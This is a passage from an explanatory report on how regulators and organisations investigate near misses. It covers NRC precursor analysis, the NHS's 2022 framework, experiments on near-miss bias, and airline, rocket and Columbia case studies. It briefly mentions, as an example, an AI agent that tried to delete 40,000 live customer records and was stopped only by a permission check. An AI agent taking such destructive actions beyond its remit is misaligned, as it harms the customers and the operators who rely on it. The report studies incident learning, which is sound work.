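If both generators had started, core damage would have required the first to fail as well. That multiplies the probability by another 0.02, to 0.0000008, or about 1 in 1.25 million. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The storm therefore counts as a precursor only because one generator failed, although the reactor was undamaged in either case.

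The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. Two generators of the same make may share a design fault or a batch of bad fuel. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one fault disables both, this adds 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 2 in a million, which makes the storm with two working generators a precursor. The real models allow for shared faults, but such faults are rare, so there is little data on them.

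The programme can also score a defect that no event ever put to the test. Suppose a generator is broken for 30 days, and its loss raises the chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. The increase is 0.00009 a year, which over 30 days adds a probability of about 7 in a million. This counts as a precursor too, even though the grid never failed and the generator was never needed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold the pressure. The lining held and nobody was hurt. The programme put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made it a significant precursor.

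Full precursor analyses take months, too long to help the NRC decide whether to send people to a plant, so its staff quickly estimate the same probability in the first days after an event. If the estimate is below about 1 in a million, they normally add no inspection. As it rises, they can choose a special inspection, then a larger augmented team, and near the top of the scale an incident investigation team whose members have had no significant part in overseeing that plant. The estimate alone doesn't settle the decision, because the ranges overlap and staff also weigh circumstances it leaves out. The storm with one failed generator would fall in the range where staff choose between a special inspection and an augmented team.

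Of the regimes here, the NRC's ties the depth of an inquiry most closely to what could have happened. It resembles the researchers' proposal to grade runway incursions by risk, but the NRC already had models of each plant and years of records on how often pumps and generators fail. A regulator without such data could still take into account that the safeguards that worked might have failed.

### The English health service changes course

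Until recently, the NHS in England used a Serious Incident Framework, whose 2015 version dealt mainly with avoidable deaths and severe harm. It also allowed staff to treat a near miss as a serious incident if the event was likely to happen again and could cause grave harm. The hospital then had to investigate and normally send a final report within 60 working days to the commissioner, the body that paid for the care. The commissioner reviewed the report and the action plan before closing the case.

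In August 2022 NHS England, the service's national leadership body, published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. It abolished the "serious incident" category and the 60-day rule. Each organisation now studies its incident record and writes a plan for responding to incidents. Depending on the event, staff may carry out a full investigation, hold a short meeting of the people involved or review a group of similar cases. If they already understand the causes and are working on them, they may decide not to examine the individual event.

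NHS England's reasons mostly concerned investigations in general rather than near misses. Staff spent effort arguing over whether an event crossed the threshold. Hospitals then produced large numbers of investigations to a deadline, many of them poor, and the same recommendations recurred while little changed on the wards. Investigating yet another fall of a well-understood type also takes staff away from preventing the next one. This is a serious objection to any broad duty to investigate, because organisations can fully comply by producing reports that teach nobody anything.

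The new framework kept some investigations compulsory. Hospitals must still investigate deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. They must also investigate errors on a national list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, whether or not the patient was seriously harmed. Reviews should ordinarily finish within one to three months, and local investigations within six. Each hospital monitors its own corrections, and commissioners no longer sign off each report.

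For every other near miss, the response depends on local judgment. A hospital may put its effort where there is most to learn. But near misses compete for attention with events that caused harm, and no patient or family is asking for an explanation. The approach works only if the people deciding what to investigate can recognize how dangerous a near miss was.

### Separate channels for candour and for investigation

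Under these duties, apart from most of the English framework, whether an event must be investigated depends on the harm it could have caused. The duties also mostly leave confidential reporting to a separate channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine American industries and finds that few schemes try both to learn from events and to hold companies to account, because the two aims call for opposite designs. The paper suggests building several schemes with one purpose each, and notes that the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

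A pilot can therefore write to ASRS in confidence while the authorities investigate the same event from radar and tower recordings. Nuclear workers can take concerns to the NRC, which tries to protect their identity, and the operator must still fix the defect. In England, the law has protected what witnesses tell a national investigation body since October 2023. The chemical rules are the exception, since they create no confidential channel and rely on workers to tell their own employer. European aviation law comes closest to combining confidential reporting with mandatory investigation, but it too requires a voluntary channel alongside the mandatory one.

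| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who must act | Time limit | Who checks the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International aviation (Annex 13) | High probability of an accident; aircraft over 2,250 kg | The country where it happened | Start immediately; report within 12 months if possible | The government that receives a recommendation replies within 90 days and monitors progress |
| European aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | A reported event that endangered, or could endanger, an aircraft or person | The company or other organisation | If it finds a risk: preliminary results in 30 days, final results in three months in principle | The organisation monitors whether it worked; the authority can require more |
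| US chemical plants (29 CFR 1910.119(m)) | A catastrophic release, or an event that could reasonably have caused one | The employer | Start within 48 hours; no limit for finishing | The employer documents it; no duty to test whether it worked |
| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix B) | Any condition adverse to quality; inquiry into cause only if significant | The plant operator | "Promptly" | The operator audits its programme; NRC inspectors examine it |
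| English health service (2022 framework) | Local choice, except never events and deaths probably due to problems in care | The hospital or other provider | Usually one to three months; six at most for local investigations | The provider |

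## What do experiments show about how people respond to a near miss?

Experiments suggest that people often treat a lucky escape as a success and so see less danger in it, a tendency called near-miss bias. They tend to rate a decision that led to a near miss about the same as one that led to a success, and afterwards they often take more risk. This bias matters wherever staff can choose what to investigate, as in English hospitals.

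Whether people also look less hard for the causes is a separate question. Most of the evidence concerns how people rate a decision, how much danger they feel and what they choose to do next. A person can approve of a decision, or feel safe, and still ask for the records. The measure closest to an investigation is information search, the effort someone spends to learn more before deciding, but experimenters have measured it much less often.

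### The project manager and the simulated mission

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and significantly worse after a failure. The NASA group showed the same pattern as the students, so familiarity with space missions was not enough to prevent it.

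Dillon and Tinsley concluded that an organisation loses a chance to learn when it does not hold managers accountable for near misses. The ratings alone don't show this, because a director can praise a manager and still order a review of the near miss.

The second set of experiments, by Dillon and Tinsley, tested people's choices in a simulated space mission. Participants entered each day's operations for a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more inclined to choose the riskier option and felt less at risk.

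Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating statistical risk, the calculated probability of failure, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. People who had read about near misses felt safer but did not necessarily think failure was less probable. The researchers suspect that people feel risk by association with past events but work out probability by applying rules. A driver may know how much a phone call raises the chance of a crash and still feel safe making one, because the last fifty calls ended without trouble.

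If this account is right, a manager who sorts reports by how alarming each event seems is more prone to the bias than one who starts from a calculated probability, as the NRC's staff do.

The experiments also cover a narrower class of events than many reporting schemes do. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes last-minute heroic rescues.

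### Disasters that almost happened

Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier decisions the next time, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. They found the same pattern in scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

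In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) produced the two readings by varying what participants were told about earlier events. One group was told nothing, another read about a near miss that had done no harm, and a third read about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences. Those who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take risks was no different, but they were more optimistic, and this optimism accounted statistically for the link between what people had read and what they decided.

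So visible damage cancelled the reassurance. This contrast does not show whether it can also make people more careful than those who have not heard about any storm.

Small details of a near miss may affect how people interpret it. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which participants felt luckier when a spinning wheel stopped next to a heavy penalty. The effect varied with whether the wheel had stopped just short of the penalty or passed through it. People can also overreact to a near miss. They often judge how probable an accident was by how close it seemed to come to happening, and in some experiments they put the chance of death higher after a near accident than after a real one.

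The wording of a report may therefore influence how much attention it gets. In the example of the AI agent that tried to delete customer records, an engineer could accurately write either that the permission check worked or that only one check kept the agent from deleting 40,000 live records.

### When should a harmless outcome reassure anyone?

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, because a good outcome can be evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed. Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence should change a person's beliefs. The probability of each explanation after the event is proportional to its probability before the event multiplied by the chance of seeing the event if that explanation were true.

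Suppose a safety manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an airport's runway signs are confusing. If they are, there is a 10% chance on any day that a crew enters a runway by mistake. If the signs are clear, the chance is 1%. Once a crew has made the mistake, a collision follows one time in five, depending only on whether another aircraft happens to be there. (All these figures are invented.) Today a crew enters by mistake and meets nobody:

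Confusing signs: 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.0160

Clear signs: 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0064

The probability that the signs are confusing is now 0.0160 ÷ (0.0160 + 0.0064), or about 71%. If the crew had hit another aircraft, the last number in both lines would be 0.20 instead of 0.80, and the answer would still be 71%.

| What the manager learns about the day | Probability that the signs are confusing |
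|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| There was no collision | 19.7% |
| No crew entered a runway by mistake | 18.5% |
| A crew entered by mistake and met nobody | 71% |
| A crew entered by mistake and hit another aircraft | 71% |

A manager should become very slightly less worried on learning only that nobody crashed, but much more worried on learning about the mistake. A collision would add no further evidence about the signs, so if the aim is to prevent the next mistake, an inquiry into the signs is as useful after the near miss as after the collision.

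The outcome of a mistake does provide evidence about anything that could have affected that outcome. Suppose the airport also has a new collision alarm, and the manager thinks it equally likely to be good or faulty. With a good alarm, 2% of mistakes end in a collision, and with a faulty one, 40% do. After one mistake without a collision, the probability that the alarm is faulty should fall from 50% to 38%. After ten such mistakes, it should be below 1%, provided they all tested the alarm in the same way. The manager should then trust the alarm more and the signs less. If the manager already knew exactly how often mistakes end in collisions, a mistake without one would be no reason to revise that figure.

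Participants in the project-manager experiment seem to have made an error by this test. Chance separated the near miss from the failure, so both should reflect on the manager's decisions in much the same way, yet participants judged the near miss more like the success. However, employers may reasonably reward results as well as judgement.

A broader version of the finding, outcome bias, has been replicated in a large study. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. The original 1988 experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They published their plan in advance and showed different people different outcomes. They again found that people rated medical decisions more highly after a success.

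The riskier choices in the simulated mission may not have been irrational. Participants who doubted that the failure data established the odds of failure could treat earlier near misses as evidence that the wheels were stronger than they looked. But they would then also have lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, and Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt less in danger without necessarily lowering that estimate. That mismatch is better evidence of an error than the riskier choice itself.

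The hurricane scenarios raise the same difficulty. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that news of a near miss can inappropriately lower people's perception of risk. They are right if only luck spared the house. But someone reading the scenario may suppose that a house that survived a storm is well built or stands on high ground, and it would then be reasonable to worry less.

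The clearest error appears in experiments where people know the odds. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. A bet on at least three paid $2, at least four paid $4, and all five paid $8. The best bet was at least three, which was worth $1.00 on average, compared with 75 cents for at least four. Yet people who had guessed well placed riskier bets in all three experiments with these payoffs. An earlier experiment with a simpler two-option measure found no such effect. Participants had won by luck rather than narrowly escaped a loss, so the result supports one part of the explanation for near-miss bias but does not test it directly.

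Most of the experiments on missions and hurricanes come from one small group of researchers, although a separate team has reported similar reactions to near losses in scenarios about cyber-attacks. Field data from the 1970s also offer some support, suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse.

Terum and Svartdal (2019), in *Lessons learned from accident and near-accident experiences in traffic*, point out that a near-accident can make drivers more careful, by alerting them to danger, or less careful, by suggesting that their margins were good enough. They asked 614 people about their driving, accidents and near-accidents. It is hard to isolate the effect of a near-accident with such a survey, because reckless drivers will have more near-accidents to report, whatever they learned from them.

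### Do people want an investigation when nobody was hurt?

The most direct evidence comes from health care. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) ran an online survey in which 212 people read about three invented hospital incidents, one involving a fall, one an X-ray and one a wrong dose. The researchers kept the events and their contributing causes the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. Each participant saw a different outcome in each story and answered questions about the staff and the need for an investigation. Participants also chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

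| What people were asked | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is an investigation? (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| How responsible were the staff? (1–5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable was the incident? (1–5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Members of the public choosing a punitive recommendation | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff choosing one | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
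| Patient-safety experts choosing one | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

After adjustment for differences between participants and stories, people rated an investigation 0.63 points more important after a death than after little or no harm (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.76). About three-fifths of that rise came between little or no harm and severe non-fatal harm, so people wanted an investigation of a serious non-fatal event nearly as much as of a death. They were least interested in investigating events with little or no harm, but that category combines near misses with minor injuries, so the survey can't isolate the response to a true near miss.

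Lea and colleagues argue that the opportunity to learn was the same in every version, because the endings differed only by chance. The Bayesian example supports this argument if investigations are meant only to find causes. But they are also meant to hold people accountable, settle compensation claims and help repair relationships. These needs are usually greater after a death, so some of the difference may be reasonable.

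The ratings also may not predict what a hospital would do. Every average was above 4 out of 5, so participants thought even the harmless incidents were well worth investigating. But they didn't have to take anyone off other work to investigate, as a manager would. Participants had also read an investigation's findings before they rated its importance, so they weren't deciding whether to look for unknown causes. The researchers recruited through the social network X, and only 41 of the participants were experts in patient safety. The researchers argue that small effects may add up, because the same bias can enter one investigation at several points and English health services report millions of incidents.

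In the survey, a patient's death made participants more likely to want to investigate and to punish, but it did not clearly improve the remedies they chose. The share of experts and healthcare staff who chose a punitive recommendation rose sharply when the patient died. Across the whole sample, participants chose 246 strong recommendations, those most likely to improve safety, after a death and 238 after little or no harm.

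Experts blamed staff less than healthcare workers or the public did, but all groups gave similar ratings for the importance of investigating. Lea and colleagues suggest that researchers test having investigators judge the events before they learn the patient's outcome.

### Experiments that record what people look up

A better test would give people the same event with different endings and count the records they request or the money they spend on information. Meyer, Broad and colleagues (2013) came close to this design in *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response*. They built a virtual living room where 356 residents of southern and central Florida could follow an approaching hurricane through television, radio, websites and neighbours' comments, and they recorded every click and its time. Beforehand, some participants read news articles about a season of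 severe, damaging storms, and others read about storms that caused little damage or never reached land.

The design therefore varied the severity of earlier events and measured information search. However, Meyer and colleagues do not say in their list of main findings whether the calm season made people search less. If it did, the cause would be unclear, because the calm-season group had also read that forecasters expected a quiet year, which is a good reason to worry less. The researchers also dropped 11 people for rushing, and one of their criteria was spending less than 15 seconds gathering information in each stage. That is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also remove people whom the calm season had made less curious.

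They did find that people who had never been through a real hurricane worried most about the simulated storm and prepared fastest. Near-miss bias could explain this, since many of the others had presumably come through their storms unhurt. But experience may also have taught them which preparations could wait, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to have lived through a hurricane.

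Two studies measured how people look for the causes of an event, but neither varied how much harm the event did. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave undergraduates and professional investigators a mock workplace incident and recorded the kind and amount of information they sought. Some had learned beforehand that a worker or a piece of equipment had a history of unsafe behaviour. This knowledge biased the responses of both groups, though a short lesson on tunnel vision, the habit of seeking evidence for one's first theory, reduced the bias. Shaklee and Fischhoff studied an earlier step, whether people check every possible cause or stop after the first. They described an event, its possible causes and a fact that implicated one of them, then asked people which question they would most like answered.

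An experimenter could combine the two approaches by giving MacLean's mock inquiry the different endings that Lea and colleagues used. Dillon and Tinsley's simulated mission would also work, because it already had buttons that gave participants more information, although the results they emphasise are about choice and felt risk. Archival studies of airlines, rockets and ships, and a flight-simulation study by Morris and Moore, are about what people learn from close calls rather than whether they decide to look into them.

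The direct evidence that people are less willing to investigate harmless events comes mainly from one survey of how important an investigation seemed. The claim that they would request less data or open fewer inquiries is an inference from that survey and from experiments on ratings, felt risk and choices. This is plausible, because people who feel safe have less reason to look further, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for near-miss bias itself.

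### Mistakes by automated cars and trains

Two experiments from 2025 tested how people react to AI mistakes, though neither compared near misses with mistakes that caused harm. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), participants rated the risk of automated driving with and without errors. Errors raised perceived risk more among people given no risk information than among those given information suggesting high risk. This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict, since a mistake is less surprising to people who already expect high risk.

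In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. It scored 95.1 on average when it made no mistakes and 65.3 when it missed somebody. The score fell to 38.3 when the people it missed were on the tracks right in front of the train. Participants considered the possible consequences of a mistake, at least when the danger was in full view. When a software agent nearly deletes a database, the only visible sign of danger may be a line in a log.

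## Do organisations learn less from events without deaths?

Records from airlines and rocket programmes suggest that organisations learn from events that were obvious failures or looked dangerous, whether or not anyone died. Airlines seem to have learned little from near misses that looked harmless. Most of this evidence measures learning by later results, usually the number of accidents. Very little measures how many investigations organisations opened or how thorough they were.

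### Airlines learn when the danger is obvious

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed data on US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events, with fixed effects, so they in effect compared each airline with itself at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the possible danger was easy to see, but not after those that gave no clear warning of it.

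Madsen explained in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from a close call if it fell into a recognised category and people already knew that category had caused accidents. A near collision in the air presumably meets both conditions, but an unfamiliar fault in a cockpit display may meet neither, however dangerous it is, so the airline may not take it seriously until it causes an accident.

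The researchers' example of an unrecognised danger is Southwest Flight 1455. On 5 March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Nobody died. Similar approaches had worked before, and the researchers call this normalisation of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing bad has followed from it. Any of those earlier landings could have prompted someone to question the approach, but a safe landing doesn't look like an event that needs review.

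Even when instruments record every near miss, people may disagree about how to interpret the numbers. The researchers cite a month of surveillance data from four airports, during which no two aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Times within three seconds of a possible collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
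|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

The researchers ask whether Atlanta was more at risk of a collision or just better at running aircraft close together. According to the university's article, near collisions at Atlanta were 31% above those at Minneapolis, but the counts in the same article give Atlanta a slightly lower rate per interaction. Memphis has by far the highest rate, though it is based on only five events. Answering the researchers' question would require looking at individual cases to find out, for example, whether the pilots had seen each other and were already braking.

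Some people in aviation learn well from near misses. Downer (2017) reviews Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of how the industry draws safety lessons from these events. Specialists may learn a great deal from the events they choose to examine while their airlines learn little from the rest.

### Failed launches and successful ones

Rocket launches make a clearer comparison, because a failed launch is hard to hide and failures are fairly common. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that launch organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those without. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned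 from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

If knowledge fades by the same percentage each year, an organisation loses half of what it learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learned from a success in less than eight months. These figures come from a statistical model that gives older launches less weight in predicting the next result, so lessons may seem to fade because people forget them or because a new rocket has made them irrelevant. The main finding may also partly reflect which programmes survived, since one that kept failing would probably have lost its funding.

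Most of these rockets carried satellites, not people, so the study mainly shows that organisations learn from expensive failures that kill nobody. A near miss, such as a rocket reaching orbit with a seal almost burned through, would normally count as a success. Organisations learned less from successes than from failures and forgot those lessons sooner, which suggests that the same is true of near misses, although the study did not compare near misses with other successes.

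Organisations forget serious failures too. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research on medicine recalls by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, who found that organisations go through cycles of learning and forgetting. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018) recount in their review, *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, how a recent recall made a company work to avoid another until profits and other goals took its attention. They conclude that failure rates can rise again unless the organisation builds the lesson into equipment or routine.

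Individuals don't always learn more from failure than from success. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study of heart surgeons whose own successes improved their later results more than their own failures did, while other surgeons' failures helped them. The reviewers suggest that surgeons attribute their own failures to things beyond their control. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* argues more broadly that people learn less from failure than from success. An organisation may be able to avoid this problem by giving the inquiry to someone who did not make the mistake.

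### Shipping companies, banks and the press

In liner shipping, which carries cargo on scheduled routes, a company's risk of a serious accident seems to have risen with its recent experience of minor incidents, and with other companies' experience of them. *Anti-Learning Behavior Toward Safety Risk* (Tong, Linderman and colleagues, 2022) estimated this effect from an archive of incidents. To explain it, the paper draws on the idea that people get used to small departures from safe practice when little harm results, and that this attitude spreads between companies.

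A simpler explanation for the first result is that a badly run company will have more minor incidents and more serious accidents, even if its staff study every one. Crowded ports or bad weather could explain the result for other companies by raising the risk for everyone at once. It also made no difference whether the other companies' incidents were of the same type or in the same region, although one would expect the closest examples to have the most influence if attitudes spread by imitation.

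Evidence from banks points the other way. Dahlin and colleagues describe research by Kim and Miner, who used banks' ratings to identify those that had come close to failing and found that near-failures affected learning more than failures did. A failed bank disappears and people forget it, but one that recovers can explain how it did so. A bank's near-failure is easier to notice than many near misses, because its difficulties are visible and probably costly. Still, investigators in other fields can also get explanations from the people involved if they survive. After the Houston collision, the NTSB could ask both pilots what they thought the controller had said.

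Publicity can also either help or hinder learning. Dahlin and colleagues compare two studies by Desai, which found that press coverage of rail accidents led companies to invest more in safety, for instance in new track, but that coverage of near misses involving air traffic controllers reduced learning from them. The reviewers suggest that outsiders see such a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, while the controllers see it as an error caught in time. The controllers may also have become more defensive under press attention. If so, a scheme that publishes every near miss under the operator's name could reduce the learning it is meant to encourage.

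### What accident records can show

Archival studies usually record near misses and later accidents, but not the follow-up in between. If accidents do not fall, it may be because nobody investigated, or because people investigated carefully but failed to make the change. Dahlin and colleagues mention one study that looked at behaviour more directly and found that smaller hospitals did more than large ones to learn from near misses and major adverse events. But because it compares hospitals with one another, it does not show whether they learn less from near misses than from deaths.

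As with ASRS, the number of recorded near misses also depends on people's willingness to report them. Suppose an airline has 200 near misses every year and its staff report 20% of them, so the records contain 40. A new safety director wins the staff's trust, reporting rises to 50%, and the records contain 100. The director also improves maintenance, and accidents fall. The records now show more near misses followed by fewer accidents, although nobody has learned anything from a near miss. Comparing the airline with itself over time does not solve this, because reporting and maintenance both changed.

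*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* describes a study of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. Reporting rates for near misses were higher where the organisation put more emphasis on safety and where more was at stake in the project.

Uneven reporting could produce some of the contrast that Madsen and colleagues found between alarming and unalarming near misses at airlines. Staff probably report alarming events more reliably, and an inaccurate count tends to make any real effect look smaller. Airlines may therefore have learned more from unalarming near misses than the study found.

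Chance can also make an airline appear to learn from its accidents. An airline that averages one accident every two years may happen to have two in a single year. It should expect far fewer the next year even if it changes nothing, and a careless analysis would count the drop as learning. Near misses do not create this problem in the same way, because the researchers do not use them to measure the result. The improvement after obviously dangerous near misses is therefore more persuasive evidence of learning than the improvement after an airline's own accidents.

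### The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle programme is a case where the inquiries are on record. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank as the shuttle Atlantis launched and damaged the left solid rocket booster. The crew completed the mission and landed safely. Strictly speaking, this was a non-fatal event because it caused minor damage, but it was a near miss for the crew because the same foam on a slightly different path could have hit the shuttle itself.

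NASA had classed some earlier losses of foam from that part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, which normally meant managers had to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. This time managers asked the tank's engineers to look for the cause but did not class the loss as an in-flight anomaly. Endeavour flew in November and Columbia on 16 January 2003, both before the engineers had finished.

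Foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Mission managers expected the damage to be a repair job after landing and did not pursue the requests, so nobody inspected it. On 1 February Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

In *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010), Desai compares the responses to the Atlantis and Columbia shuttle flights. There was little follow-up after Atlantis. After Columbia, NASA suspended shuttle flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes. The investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business. Desai attributes the difference to NASA regarding the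 Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure.

The two events had a similar cause, but the search for information after them differed greatly. Some of that difference was reasonable, because seven deaths also called for accountability. Hindsight also makes the Atlantis strike stand out. Shuttles came back with many other faults that never destroyed one, and a fair judgment of the managers would have to consider how the strike compared with those faults in October 2002.

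The decision about the pictures is a different kind of failure. Managers made it before anyone knew how Columbia's flight would end, and they may have judged the strike by earlier strikes, which every crew had survived. The pictures might also have helped the people on board, whereas an ordinary investigation can only help later crews.

NASA already had something close to mandatory follow-up in its anomaly label. The label failed to force a decision after Atlantis because managers could choose not to apply it.

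### Answering to a superior

People who do examine a near miss may still avoid the most useful lesson. Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied what pilots learn from near accidents. They expected people to learn most from imagining how their own actions could have led to a better outcome, as in "if I had checked the altitude sooner, we wouldn't have come so close". Psychologists call this an upward, self-focused counterfactual. The thought "at least we didn't crash" compares the event with a worse outcome and doesn't identify anything the pilot could change. Morris and Moore also expected people who had to answer to a superior to be less willing to criticise themselves.

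They tested this in two studies. In one, they looked for self-critical thoughts and lessons in reports that experienced pilots had sent to NASA's confidential system. In the other, college students operated a flight simulator under different conditions of accountability. Both studies supported the predictions. Pilots who answered to supervisors were less likely to consider what they could have done better, and so less likely to draw a lesson.

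Pilots with an employer may differ from other pilots in their training and the kind of flying they do, so the reports alone cannot show that accountability caused the difference. The reports also contain only what pilots chose to write, and some may have been more candid in private. The simulator experiment controls for differences between pilots, but its participants were students, who had no careers at risk. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that confidentiality helps people think about their own mistakes as well as report them.

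What people have to account for may also matter. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, compared participants who were accountable for how they made a decision with participants accountable only for the result. The first group distinguished more sharply between a clear win and a win that was nearly a loss. A manager who asks a crew how they decided to continue an approach may therefore learn more than one who asks only whether they landed safely.

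Self-criticism can lead investigators to focus on human error and overlook other remedies. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) found that thinking about how an accident could have gone differently led many participants to choose remedies aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies had little appeal otherwise. A pilot who resolves to check the altitude has learned something useful, but an airline that does nothing more may leave a confusing chart in use. Dahlin and colleagues cite Perrow's work on industrial accidents, in which the original inquiries blamed operators for 70% to 80% of the accidents, while a re-examination put the figure at 30% to 40%.

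### Helping people recognise a near miss

Organisations can make their staff more alert to near misses. In the NASA mission records, a stronger emphasis on safety was associated with more reporting. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* describes laboratory experiments in which emphasising safety helped people tell a near miss from a success. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages about accountability, project importance and avoiding risk made participants examine near misses more critically.

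This seems to conflict with Morris and Moore, who found that accountability made people learn less. The results may differ because their pilots had to criticise their own flying, while people who review a project can be critical with less harm to themselves. If so, an organisation might protect those who report their own near misses and hold somebody else accountable for reviewing the reports properly. The messages take little effort to introduce, but participants had only just read them, and staff who see the same words on a poster every morning may soon stop noticing them.

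Making people feel safe to speak up may do little to increase reporting of the near misses that organisations overlook most. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* quotes health care researchers who found that psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, had a huge effect on people's willingness to report events in which harm "nearly happened". It made almost no difference for events in which harm "could have happened" but was not close. People who see nothing alarming in an event have little reason to report it, even when they aren't afraid to.

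Routine reviews avoid this problem because they take place whether or not anyone was alarmed. Dahlin and colleagues describe Israeli fighter crews who meet after every mission to compare the aircraft's camera footage with what they remember, and often find that their memories were wrong. They also cite laboratory research in which people who had succeeded at a task improved more after reviewing what had gone wrong than after reviewing what had gone right or doing no review. A fighter squadron can do this after each flight. An airline with thousands of flights a day would have to choose which ones to review, and if it chose only those that had frightened somebody, it would miss landings like the earlier ones at Burbank.

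## Does following up near-miss reports prevent later accidents?

Workers whose employers respond well to near-miss reports seem to have fewer accidents afterwards, and derailments fell at some American railway sites that acted on confidential reports. It is less clear how much of this benefit came from investigating causes rather than from quick repairs. None of this research compared workplaces where follow-up was mandatory with those where it was optional.

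Some safety guidance makes a stronger claim. According to OSHwiki, an online guide from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), studies show that promoting near-miss reporting reduces accidents. But a report can prevent accidents only if somebody acts on it. Haas, Demich and McGuire observe in *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management* that most companies require these reports, but it is unclear what value they have, if any, or how they influence what companies do next.

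### Japanese workers and their employers' responses

Inagaki, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between a company's adequate response to near-misses and occupational accidents*, followed 2,755 workers in Japan for a year. All of them had experienced and reported a near miss. Their companies responded adequately in 59.0% of cases, inadequately in 30.1%, and not at all in 10.8%.

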